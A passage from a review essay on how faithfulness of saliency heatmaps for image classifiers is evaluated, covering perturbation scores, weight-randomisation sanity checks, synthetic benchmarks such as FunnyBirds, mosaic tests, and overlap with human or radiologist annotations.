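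Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this notice but fail in other cases. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, changing only one leaves the penalty in place. Both factors would therefore score zero, although together they caused the penalty. For this reason, Shanklin and colleagues offer no general rule for interactions.

### Whether this makes the test human-centred

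Their argument brings human purposes into model-centred evaluation, but only in choosing what to test. Once a lender has fixed the reference, the assessment rule and the aggregation rule, the model's scores alone determine which notice is more faithful. An applicant's opinion of a notice doesn't change its accuracy, so the argument for keeping human taste out of faithfulness tests still holds.

A test of faithfulness can't be neutral about what the heatmap is for. In the husky example, heatmap A is better for predicting what happens if one region is covered, and heatmap B is better for finding which pair of regions to remove. Which one is more faithful depends on the use. Researchers who report only a deletion score have chosen a use, even if they don't mention it.

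Researchers might pick a purpose after seeing which measure favours their method. Shanklin and colleagues want evaluators to publish their choices and the reasons for them, which makes this easier to spot. Stating both before running the test would be safer. It would still take a study of applicants to find out whether those who receive a faithful notice understand it and correct their records.

### Different questions need different heatmaps

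*Rethinking Saliency Maps* classifies the questions users might ask about an output in two ways. A question can be about a single class ("Why husky?") or contrastive ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?"). Questions also differ in level of detail, since "Why husky?" is about one breed and "Why dog?" is about a whole group of classes. Fur texture might help distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why the animal is a dog and not a cat.

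If covering a region lowers "husky" and "shih-tzu" equally, the region is evidence for both breeds and doesn't explain the choice between them, but a deletion score for "husky" alone would miss this. The paper proposes four new scores, all based on blacking out the top 10% to 90% of pixels:

| Question | What the score records |
|---|---|
| Why this class and not that one? | The gap between the two classes' probabilities |
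| Why this class and not others in its group? | The fall in this class and the rise in the others |
| Why this group? | The average fall across the group's classes |
| Why this group and not that one? | The fall in one group and the rise in the other |

The argument that one score can't serve every question is convincing, but the experiments give less reason to think that the question changes which heatmap method is best. The researchers tested methods on four networks and adapted them to each question where necessary. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, all four new scores ranked the five methods in the same order: iterated integrated attributions (IIA), Grad-CAM, Score-CAM, SHAP and integrated gradients. The ordinary deletion score also ranked IIA first, though it swapped Grad-CAM with Score-CAM and SHAP with integrated gradients. An engineer would need a new heatmap for each question but might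 be able to use the same method to make them all.

Three of the paper's four authors had helped to develop IIA, the winner. When an older contrastive score ranked IIA only third, they argued that the ranking was inconsistent with how focused IIA's heatmaps look, and that the older score might be at fault. But a faithfulness test is supposed to ignore how focused a heatmap looks.

### Making the score the target

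If researchers accept insertion and deletion as measures of faithfulness, they can search directly for the heatmap with the best scores. Møller and colleagues do this by training a second network to rank pixels. At each training step, they keep a random number of the top-ranked pixels and replace the rest with black, blur or noise. They then adjust the second network, leaving the original unchanged, to raise the probability of the class that the original network predicted. Because the number of pixels kept varies, this improves the whole insertion curve on average.

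Once trained on 10,000 images, the method can explain a new one without a search, which makes it over 3,000 times faster than RISE. Møller and colleagues tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with four networks, and scored each explanation by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score. Their method averaged 0.494, against 0.422 for RISE. It came first for three networks but fifth for VGG16, where it was 0.139 behind RISE. They think this is because it predicts a ranking without checking it against the network's output for that image, so it sometimes marks the wrong area.

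They also ran checks they had not optimised for. Their heatmaps changed least of all when they added slight noise to the photographs, and changed almost completely when they scrambled the network's weights. With ResNet-50, blacking out 16.8% of the image, in the order the heatmap ranked its pixels, was enough to change the label, compared with 24.2% for RISE. This blackout check closely resembles the deletion test, so success on it is unsurprising. The scrambling check is more independent and makes it unlikely that the method merely outlines objects, but it doesn't show whether the marked pixels affect the network as they do in the intact photograph.

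*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) tested this with a more aggressive optimiser. For each photograph, the optimiser searches for five nested masks that keep between 90% and 10% of the image and maximise the class score. The heatmap is the average of these masks. This method got the highest insertion scores in the study, but its heatmaps were noisy and fragmented.

To find out how the network produced those scores, they first identified the internal channels that supported its answer for the intact photograph. They switched off one channel at a time, always the one whose loss hurt most, until the class probability had halved. Then they repeated the insertion test with those channels off. They call the share of the insertion score that remained ρ. If a heatmap brings back the original evidence, ρ should be low, because the channels that process that evidence no longer work.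 These are the results for ResNet-50 on 3,000 ImageNet photographs:

| Heatmap method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | ρ (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.382 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 |
| Direct optimisation | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 |
| Direct optimisation with a strict constraint | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 |
| Direct optimisation with a looser constraint | 0.626 | 0.093 | 0.458 |

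The optimised heatmaps kept 82% of their insertion score after the channels that had supported the original answer were switched off. Switching off the same number of random channels made almost no difference to any method, so general damage to the network does not explain the low values for RISE and Grad-CAM. Zhang and McMillan conclude that the optimiser had found pixels that produced the right class through other parts of the network.

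A second test supports this. Given an all-black image, the optimiser got ResNet-50 to predict the requested class for 97.1% of targets. A black image contains no evidence for any class, so the optimiser must have created the evidence through the masking pattern.

Their remedy blocks any step of the search that would move the network's internal values further from those for the intact photograph. With the strict version, ρ fell to the level of ordinary methods and the success rate on black images fell to 0.1%. The insertion score fell from 0.849 to 0.590, which removed most of the optimiser's lead over the best existing method, at 0.566.

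The value of ρ depends on how the researchers choose channels and switch them off, and setting channels to zero can itself put a network into an unnatural state. On a vision transformer, a similar test that masked patches gave 0.453 for direct optimisation, only slightly better than the 0.467 and 0.462 of two existing methods, so it did not single out the optimiser. The black-image test still singled it out, with a success rate of 99.5%. Zhang and McMillan note that more realistic replacements might allow less rerouting.

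### The case for optimising anyway

Møller and colleagues argue that if a good area under these curves is desirable, optimising it directly is a principled way to obtain it. On this view, a high score can't be cheating, because the score defines faithfulness. Researchers who use insertion to choose between existing heatmap methods are already selecting for high scores, only less efficiently. Direct optimisation at least makes the goal explicit, and it shows how far other methods fall short of the best possible score.

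Rerouting isn't an error under that definition. The pixels that Zhang and McMillan's optimiser chose produced the class score when the program restored them, which is all that insertion measures. The optimised heatmap may be the right answer for an engineer who wants to know which few pixels would make a classifier output "wolf".

The defence fails when the heatmap is supposed to explain the output for the intact photograph, as most readers will assume it is. An engineer who removed the marked pixels to fix the husky classifier might leave it just as reliant on snow. There is a hint of this in the table, where direct optimisation had the best insertion score but the worst deletion score. For this use, a high insertion score is only evidence of faithfulness, and weaker evidence when a program has searched for ways to raise the score.

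Optimised heatmaps are not necessarily misleading. Møller and colleagues' network must learn one way of ranking pixels that works across thousands of images, and it trains with three replacements, so it has less freedom to exploit the quirks of a single photograph. Their heatmaps also do well on both insertion and deletion. But because they trained and tested with the same kinds of replacement, those scores can't rule out rerouting. The channel test and the black-image test would be a fairer check of their method than another insertion score.

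## Tests in which the right answer is known in advance

A perturbation test infers what a classifier relies on from how it responds to altered images, but that response can mislead. Researchers can instead set up cases in which they know something about the correct heatmap in advance. They can scramble what a network has learned, which should change its heatmaps. They can also build images in which only certain regions contain evidence for a class, so a correct heatmap should mark those regions.

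### Scrambling the weights or the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a weight test and a label test. In the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. After each step they recomputed the heatmap for the same image and compared it with the original. In the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network does no better than chance on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels. For example, if a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same heatmaps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the heatmaps couldn't be explaining how the network links scans to diagnoses.

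The researchers tested an Inception network trained on ImageNet and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They compared heatmaps by eye and with several measures, including rank correlation and structural similarity (SSIM), which scores how alike two pictures are patch by patch.

| Heatmap method | After scrambling the weights | After shuffling the labels |
|---|---|---|
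| Gradients | Changes | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes, but still marks most of the digit |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Outline stays, signs change | Outline stays, signs change |

Gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies its heatmap by Grad-CAM's.

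Adebayo and colleagues used a very small network to show why a heatmap can trace an object without depending much on training. The network slides one three-by-three-pixel filter over a greyscale image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on the filter and on which of the nine nearby results were positive. In a flat area, such as a clear sky, the pattern of positive results is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge shows up in the heatmap even if the filter is random. When a method multiplies gradients by pixel values, the picture also remains visible in the product even if the gradients are noise.

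An ordinary edge detector produces pictures very similar to some of these heatmaps. Someone who sees a dog's outline in a heatmap may take it as a sign that the network recognised the dog. Adebayo and colleagues describe this as a risk of confirmation bias.

### Replies to the failures

The earliest reply came from Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the developers of integrated gradients. Their paper, *A Note about*, responded to a workshop version of the work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). They attributed their method's poor result to black pixels and to ignoring the signs of the scores. Integrated gradients normally gives black pixels a score of zero, and nearly 80% of a typical handwritten-digit image is black, so two heatmaps of the same digit agree on most pixels whatever the networks have learned. When Sundararajan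 and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between heatmaps fell to about 0.4, roughly what they got by multiplying the digit by random numbers. When they kept the signs, it fell to zero.

In their full paper, Adebayo and colleagues report results with and without signs, and agree that the signed correlation drops to zero almost at once. The remaining dispute is about what a reader sees. A heatmap that shows only the size of each score will look much the same for a trained and a scrambled network, so heatmaps displayed that way do fail the test. Sundararajan and Taly concede that nobody had yet established how viewers interpret the difference.

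Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blamed the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a random network may respond to it, as a trained network should. The two heatmaps would then be similar even if the method were perfect.

Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of what is visible. In one, they placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the picture from a particular group of classes. After training, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation marked the espresso and left out the baboon, while a random network's heatmaps covered both, so guided backpropagation passed the test. The evidence is example heatmaps rather than similarity scores, and the network was right only about 77% of the time, but the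 examples are enough to show that guided backpropagation can depend on training. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that a carefully designed version of the test may be too weak to separate the methods people use.

### Why the test cannot rank methods

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from two tests that gave conflicting results. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation do badly in tests that scramble the model's weights. But they clearly beat gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients when Binder and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked regions of 1,000 photographs with blurred patches. Most of the team had helped to develop relevance propagation, and they acknowledge that a perturbation test is not a neutral way to compare the methods. However, they also gave reasons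 to distrust the scrambling test that don't depend on that comparison.

One problem with the randomisation test is that it rewards noise. Two unrelated patterns of noise have a structural similarity close to zero, which is nearly the best possible score, so a method that ignored the network and drew random dots would score very well. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they do well on the test. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, a 2025 comparison using remote-sensing images, gave random heatmaps the highest average score, 0.97, on one of its randomisation metrics.

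Scrambling the weights from the top layer down also leaves much of the network intact at first. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, whether its weights are learned or random. A faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank in both cases. Strong signals also tend to persist through scrambled layers. Suppose one group of units has activations at least five times as large as those of another group of the same size, and makes a positive contribution to a unit with random weights. By Binder and colleagues' formula, the weaker group then has at most about a 6% chance of contributing more. In networks with skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged, scrambling a single layer may barely alter the class scores, so the heatmap has little change to reflect.

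This second objection is weaker once every layer is random. Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation's heatmaps hardly changed even then, though Yona and Greenfeld's explanation, that a random network also responds to the only object in the picture, could still apply. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether scrambling changes a heatmap at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

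Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. Their "smooth" version averages the heatmaps of 50 slightly noisy copies of each image before comparing them, and scrambles the network from the bottom up. Gradient methods lost some of their advantage, but the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Their "efficient" version drops the comparison of pictures and measures how much more disordered a heatmap becomes:

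Score = ( ξ(scrambled) − ξ(original) ) / ξ(original)

Here ξ is the entropy of the heatmap's scores, which is higher when they are spread more evenly over the range of values. Pure noise should score about zero because it is equally disordered before and after the network is scrambled. This measure therefore avoids rewarding noise, but it assumes that a scrambled network should produce a disordered heatmap. The small network of Adebayo and colleagues shows that random filters can still respond to edges in an orderly way. None of the ten heatmap methods tested did best across the four combinations of network and dataset.

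A pass therefore establishes very little. A method that computed an accurate heatmap of the husky photograph and then reversed it, giving the snow the lowest score, would still pass, because its heatmaps would change after scrambling just as much as the accurate ones. Researchers still use the test to support new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes low similarity after scrambling to suggest that the marked regions are "what the model sees", which doesn't follow. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) also cite sanity checks as validation for heatmaps of video classifiers, but they include two control maps that ignore the video's content, one centred and one random. The centred map is useful because many videos have their subject in the middle.

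### Birds with removable parts

Researchers can run a more demanding test by planting evidence in images and checking which regions a heatmap highlights, not just whether it changes. They know where the evidence is because they put it there, so they don't have to rely on an annotator's opinion of what matters.

For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) invented 50 bird species and rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images of them. They drew the species at random from the 2,592 possible combinations of four kinds of beak, three of eyes, four of feet, nine of tail and six of wings. Background objects, lighting and viewpoint vary but don't reveal the species.

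Each bird is a computer model, so a program can render it again without its beak, leaving no hole or grey patch. Hesse and colleagues also removed random parts from the birds in half of the training images. For these incomplete birds, the network learned to treat every species with the remaining parts as equally likely. A bird without a beak is therefore the kind of image the network was trained on, which avoids the main weakness of blacking out pixels.

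They score a heatmap's correctness as follows:

1. Add up the heatmap's scores over the pixels of each of the five parts.
2. Render the bird five more times, each time without one part, and record the fall in the class score.
3. Compute the rank correlation between the heatmap's totals and the falls.
4. Average the correlation over all test images, halve it and add 0.5.

A perfect ranking scores 1 and an unrelated one about 0.5. Suppose that removing the beak does the most damage, followed by the tail, wings, feet and eyes. A heatmap that swaps the beak and the tail but ranks the other parts correctly has a correlation of 0.9, which becomes a score of 0.95.

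Completeness measures whether the heatmap marks enough parts to identify the species without marking irrelevant ones. Contrastivity measures whether the heatmap changes correctly with the class. To test this, the researchers choose two other species, each sharing a different pair of parts with the bird, and check that the heatmap for each species gives more weight to the pair that species shares, which guessing would get right half the time.

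They tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. These are the results for three widely used heatmap methods:

| Heatmap method | Network | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | VGG16 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | Vision transformer | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
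| Grad-CAM | VGG16 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Grad-CAM | Vision transformer | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| RISE | VGG16 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| RISE | ResNet-50 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| RISE | Vision transformer | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The methods were fairly good at finding the parts that mattered but much worse at ranking them. Grad-CAM's correctness of 0.55 on ResNet-50 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.10. The highest correctness among the 24 combinations was RISE's 0.79 on the transformer, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.58. On that transformer, Grad-CAM did no better than chance at telling which parts belonged to which species. Small differences mean little, since training a network a second time shifted the overall average by up to 0.039.

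Low correctness may be partly due to the test itself, because removing one part at a time understates the importance of parts that provide the same evidence, such as a beak and a tail that each identify the species. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that, for simplicity, they assume the network processes each part separately, and suggest that a single score per part may be too simple to describe how the network actually works.

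### Mosaics of photographs

Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and Parés (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, calculate the Focus score on two-by-two mosaics of real photographs, two from the class to be explained and two from other classes. The score is the share of the heatmap's positive values that falls on the two photographs of the right class, so a random heatmap gets about 0.5. They found relevance propagation and Grad-CAM consistently reliable, while SmoothGrad and integrated gradients produced much the same heatmap for every class.

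Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, extended the Focus score to negative values, which should fall on the photographs of other classes. As in a medical test, results can then be counted as true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. These counts give measures such as specificity, the share of a heatmap's values on the wrong photographs that is negative. The new measures revealed a weakness that the Focus score had not detected. B-cos networks, which are designed to produce their own heatmaps, put most of their positive values in the right place but had a specificity near zero because they produced hardly any negative values.

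Fresz and colleagues also checked whether Focus ranks methods in the same order from one mosaic to the next. With a ResNet-50, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.88 for mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 for 10,000 mosaics drawn from all of ImageNet. With a smaller VGG network, it stayed below 0.6. Tomsett and colleagues had found at most 0.48 for perturbation measures, though with different heatmap methods. Even a very consistent score can be misleading, because, as Fresz and colleagues point out, a heatmap that marked one pixel in the right photograph would get a perfect result while explaining almost nothing.

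### Must an accurate network use the planted evidence?

A mosaic test works only if evidence for a class lies mainly in photographs of that class, which isn't true for the husky classifier. In a mosaic of two wolves in snow and two huskies in snow, a faithful heatmap for "wolf" would mark the snow in all four photographs and get a Focus score of about 0.5. A misleading heatmap that marked only the wolves' faces would score 1. Using a classifier with high accuracy partly guards against this, since one that confused the two animals whenever it snowed would do badly on a varied test set, but even an accurate classifier can use evidence that two classes share. Fresz and colleagues found much lower Focus scores for mosaics of two similar breeds, the Bernese and the Greater Swiss mountain dog, where features in one dog's photograph may be real evidence for the other breed.

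FunnyBirds makes a similar assumption in one component of its completeness score. A network that identifies nearly every species must use some set of parts that distinguishes them, but several sets may do so. If the beak and tail are enough, and so are the wings and eyes, a network could rely on the beak and tail while a heatmap marked the wings and eyes. The component would give this incorrect heatmap a full score because it compares each heatmap with whichever sufficient set fits it best. The correctness score avoids this problem by measuring what the network does when a part is missing, so its "right answer" is partly measured, as in a perturbation test, rather than known in advance.

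Another solution is to restrict the network. Fresz and colleagues describe a stricter mosaic by Rao and colleagues, who attach a separate output to each of the four photographs so that a class score can depend on only one of them. Any value the heatmap puts on the other three is then certainly wrong, however accurate the network is. The design still doesn't test whether the heatmap marks the right place within the photograph that the score depends on.

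### Do the results carry over?

Hesse and colleagues tried more realistic backgrounds and textured birds and found that their results hardly changed. They also argue that their findings match earlier work on real photographs. This evidence gives only moderate support, because the ranking of the methods changed between networks even on the same birds.

A method that does well on one benchmark can do poorly on another, as integrated gradients did. In FunnyBirds it was on average the best of the methods that work with any of the three networks, with a contrastivity of at least 0.91 on each. In the mosaics of Fresz and colleagues it scored close to chance on most measures. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* reports a result between these two. There, a network answers questions about rendered scenes of simple objects, and the score is the share of the top-ranked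 pixels that lie on the objects relevant to the question. Integrated gradients averaged 0.53, the same as guided backpropagation, while relevance propagation reached 0.72. The gap between integrated gradients and relevance propagation shrank from 0.19 to 0.08 for relevant regions of more than 1,000 pixels, so the comparison also depends on the size of the objects.

The results for integrated gradients probably conflict partly because the tests treat signs differently. FunnyBirds sums positive and negative values within each part, so noise largely cancels out. Focus counts only positive values, so noise in the wrong photographs lowers the score. Consistent with this, when Hesse and colleagues discarded the signs, contrastivity fell from 0.98 to 0.86 on ResNet-50 and from 0.91 to 0.74 on the transformer. A high score for the signed heatmap is therefore weak evidence for the quality of a heatmap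 that shows users only positive values.

### Passing without helping anyone

Tests with known answers are more useful for ruling out heatmap methods than for showing that they help people. If a method's heatmaps don't change when the network loses everything it learned, they can't help anyone debug that network, even if they look natural. This is a serious objection to judging heatmaps by their appeal. But passing such a test doesn't show that a method is useful, since people may learn nothing from a heatmap that highlights the right place.

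Hesse and colleagues tried once to account for the reader in an automatic test. They examined ProtoPNet, a network that explains its answer by pairing patches of a photograph with patches from training images that it treats as similar. Of 1,000 patches, only 510 touched the same kind of bird part as their match, and about a quarter touched no part of the bird. The researchers assumed that people don't find a beak similar to a wing, and concluded that many of the pairs would mean nothing to a reader. They report that the user study *HIVE* had reached a similar conclusion. The assumption is reasonable for cartoon birds, but a test based on it detects only an obvious kind of failure. None of the FunnyBirds scores would reveal the subtler problem that Colin and colleagues suspected with foxes, in which a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is.

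## Human annotations and ratings of heatmaps

Most photographs contain no planted evidence, so researchers often use human judgement as the standard instead. Some ask annotators to outline the object in a photograph, then measure how much a heatmap overlaps with the outline. Others ask people for their opinion of the heatmaps. Neither approach tests whether a heatmap helps anyone do a task better.

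### How overlap measures work

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the pointing game, the simplest overlap measure. A program finds the highest-scoring pixel in the heatmap for a class. If that pixel lies on an annotated object of the class, the program counts a hit, and otherwise a miss:

Accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

Intersection over union (IoU) compares areas instead of checking one point. The program first applies a threshold to turn the heatmap into a marked region, then calculates:

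IoU = area inside both the marked region and the outline / area inside at least one of them

A perfect match gives 1 and no overlap gives 0. A third measure, the share of the heatmap's total score that falls inside the outline, needs no threshold. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) calls it the energy-based pointing game.

Suppose the husky photograph consists of 16 equal squares, and the annotator's box around the dog covers six of them. With invented scores, the two heatmaps might do as follows:

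| | Face map | Snow map |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring square | On the muzzle: hit | In the snow: miss |
| Squares above the threshold | 4 | 5 |
| Of these, inside the box | 3 | 1 |
| IoU | 3 / (6 + 4 − 3) = 0.43 | 1 / (6 + 5 − 1) = 0.10 |
| Share of total score inside the box | 16 / 20 = 0.80 | 3 / 20 = 0.15 |

The snow map loses on every measure, although it is the faithful one.

Overlap scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. Zhang and colleagues found that always pointing at the middle of the picture scored 69.5% in the pointing game on PASCAL VOC, whose photographs have large, often central objects. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored 68.1% for one network. On COCO, which has more crowded scenes, pointing at the middle scored only 27.7%. Selvaraju and colleagues objected that the pointing game measures only precision, because every heatmap has a highest point even if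 the object isn't in the picture. In their version, a heatmap also scores a hit if it stays below a threshold when the object is absent.

The measures can also rank methods in opposite orders. Zhang and colleagues developed a plain version of their heatmap method and a contrastive version, which subtracts the evidence against a class from the evidence for it. With the same network design, the contrastive version scored 85.1% in the pointing game on PASCAL VOC, compared with 79.3% for the plain version. But it did worse when the task was to draw a box around the main object in ImageNet photographs with an IoU of at least 0.5, failing on 57.0% of them, compared with 38.7% for the plain version. The contrastive heatmaps usually marked only the most distinctive part of an object, so they could score a hit without covering enough of the object to produce a good box.

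Resolution also matters, because a heatmap can't be finer than the grid on which it was computed. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) combined heatmaps from several layers of a network, some with finer grids than others, and this raised pointing-game accuracy by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects but by only 1 point for the largest. A method can therefore gain a lot in overlap simply by using a finer grid.

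### The assumption behind an outline

An overlap measure tests faithfulness only if the model uses the evidence that people would use. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues point out that annotations show where the target is, not what the model relied on.

Zhang and colleagues published an example of this difference. Their heatmap for "sink" marked the tap, which they called a typical failure. They explained that taps and sinks often appear together, so the network's attention "falsely focuses" on the tap. The heatmap fails to locate the sink, but it may well describe the classifier correctly, since training on images that nearly always show both objects puts little pressure on a network to distinguish them. Zhang and colleagues wanted to use classifiers to locate objects, and the pointing game suits that purpose, but it becomes a problem when researchers use it to measure faithfulness.

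A similar doubt applies to *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (Mohseni and Ragan, 2018). Mohseni and Ragan asked ten people to circle the area most important for recognising the object in each of 100 ImageNet photographs, and compared the circled areas with LIME heatmaps for an Inception network. Precision, the share of LIME's marked area that people had also marked, was 0.39. Recall, the share of people's area that LIME had marked, was 0.58. They took the low precision as a sign that LIME marks irrelevant regions, such as two patches outside the body of a cat, but the annotations can't show whether the network used those patches.

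Samek and colleagues reported in 2015 that more accurate classifiers tended to have more intuitive heatmaps. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that this trend has since reversed. They used an online game to collect maps of the regions that people consider important for recognising objects, and compared these with gradient maps from networks built over about a decade. The best match was a ResNet-50 trained adversarially, on images altered slightly to mislead it. Its maps accounted for about half the variation in people's maps. Agreement fell steeply among more accurate networks, which Linsley and colleagues say exploit background textures, and even labels in the picture, that people consider less important.

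Some of that decline might occur because gradient maps describe the newer networks less faithfully. But if the finding is even partly right, overlap with human annotations is becoming a worse test of faithfulness. Linsley and colleagues also trained networks to produce gradient maps that resemble people's maps. These networks became better at predicting the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual systems, which suggests that the training changed how they process images, not just how their heatmaps look.

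An overlap score can change with the model even when the heatmap method stays the same. For example, *EvalAttAI* (2023) notes that adversarially trained models tend to produce more plausible heatmaps. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) suggests running the pointing game alongside a perturbation test. If altering the marked pixels has a large effect on the class score but the heatmap's highest pixel lies outside the object, the classifier may have learned something effective but counterintuitive. A low overlap score then becomes a reason to examine the model, though any conclusion is only as reliable as the perturbation test.

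### Heatmaps against radiologists

In the early 2020s, researchers compared heatmaps of chest X-rays with outlines by radiologists. The test set contained 668 X-rays from 500 patients. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten findings, such as an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or an implanted device. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings as a human benchmark. The researchers tested seven heatmap methods, and Grad-CAM generally did best.

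Averaged over the ten findings, Grad-CAM's IoU was 24.0% lower than the human benchmark, and its accuracy in a version of the pointing game was 29.4% lower. The IoU gap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2%. Grad-CAM did worst on small and irregularly shaped findings, probably in part because it stretched a grid of 14 by 14 cells over an image about 2,000 pixels wide. Including a human benchmark was sensible because experts' outlines also differ. Their highest average IoU for any finding was 0.72, so a perfect score of 1 would have been an unrealistic target.

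The networks identified pacemakers, tubes and other devices very accurately, yet Grad-CAM's IoU for them was only 0.163. The researchers acknowledged that their results couldn't establish whether the networks recognised devices from something else in the image, Grad-CAM failed to show what the networks used, or both. The low IoU does show that those heatmaps were a poor substitute for a radiologist's outline, which matters if software presents them to doctors as the location of a disease. But it is weak evidence about faithfulness, and the figures describe only convolutional networks of that time.

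### Training that moves heatmaps onto tumours

If the model can cause a low overlap score, developers may try to raise the score by training the model differently. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) examined one such technique, Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency. Without using tumour outlines, it rewards a classifier during training when transforming an image, such as by flipping it, changes the classifier's Grad-CAM heatmap in the same way.

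They trained a ResNet-50 with and without this reward to tell three types of brain tumour apart. The data were 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, on which experienced radiologists had outlined the tumours. The researchers divided the patients into five groups and tested on each group in turn. These are the averages:

| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
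| Pointing game | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of heatmap score on the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Overlap improved for all three types of tumour. One of the three faithfulness scores improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. A developer who looked only at the pointing game might have reported that the explanations had improved.

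The results don't rule out an improvement in faithfulness. The changes in insertion and deletion scores were no larger than the usual variation between the groups of patients, which was 0.06 to 0.07. The scores also come from two different networks, which makes them harder to compare. Akter and colleagues used one dataset, one network design, one heatmap method and one random seed, and they didn't measure the consistency that the technique was meant to produce. They rightly conclude only that better overlap did not establish better faithfulness.

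The network with ordinary training and the one with consistency training both classified more than 94% of the pituitary tumours correctly, but the highest point of the heatmap lay on the tumour in only 7% and 13% of cases respectively. Earlier research on the same dataset had shown that the type of tumour can be predicted from the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice, without looking at the tumour. If the networks used these cues, a heatmap that missed the tumour could correctly show what the network relied on, and training that moved the heatmap onto the tumour could have made it less accurate. Akter and colleagues didn't test which cues the networks used.

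### When overlap goes with a correct diagnosis

Overlap can still be informative about something other than faithfulness. *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence* (Thijssen, Dehghani and colleagues, 2025) examines four algorithms that classify colorectal polyps (growths in the bowel) as benign or premalignant. The study used 2,133 images of 376 polyps from 195 patients. A research physician outlined each polyp, and laboratory analysis of the tissue provided the correct diagnosis.

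With all four algorithms, the diagnosis was more often correct when a larger share of the Grad-CAM heatmap lay on the polyp. The odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.3% to 3.9% higher for each additional percentage point, depending on the algorithm, which compounds to 14% to 47% for ten points.

The most accurate algorithm's diagnoses were more often correct when the heatmap left more of the polyp uncovered. The other three algorithms showed the opposite tendency, but none of these results remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A small heatmap in the middle of the polyp was thus a better sign of a correct diagnosis than a large one that covered the whole polyp and much of the surrounding tissue.

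Given this association, a heatmap that lies mostly off the polyp gives the endoscopist some reason to distrust the diagnosis. Thijssen and colleagues suggest moving the endoscope and taking another image, but they didn't test whether this helps. Blur or poor lighting might both displace the heatmap and make the diagnosis less accurate. In that case, a better image would improve the diagnosis, but a program that only moved the heatmap onto the polyp would not.

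The position of the heatmap might also just reflect the algorithm's confidence. In the chest X-ray comparison, heatmaps overlapped more with the radiologists' outlines when the network was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.285. If the same is true of polyps, showing the confidence as a number might be just as useful as showing the heatmap. Thijssen and colleagues didn't include confidence in their analysis.

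The algorithms were also weak. The best classified 79.3% of the images correctly, while a program that called every polyp premalignant would have been right for 348 of the 376 polyps (93%). Thijssen and colleagues acknowledge that the association may not hold for better algorithms. The association also doesn't show that the heatmaps are faithful, or that endoscopists who see them make better diagnoses.

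### Satisfaction and trust scales

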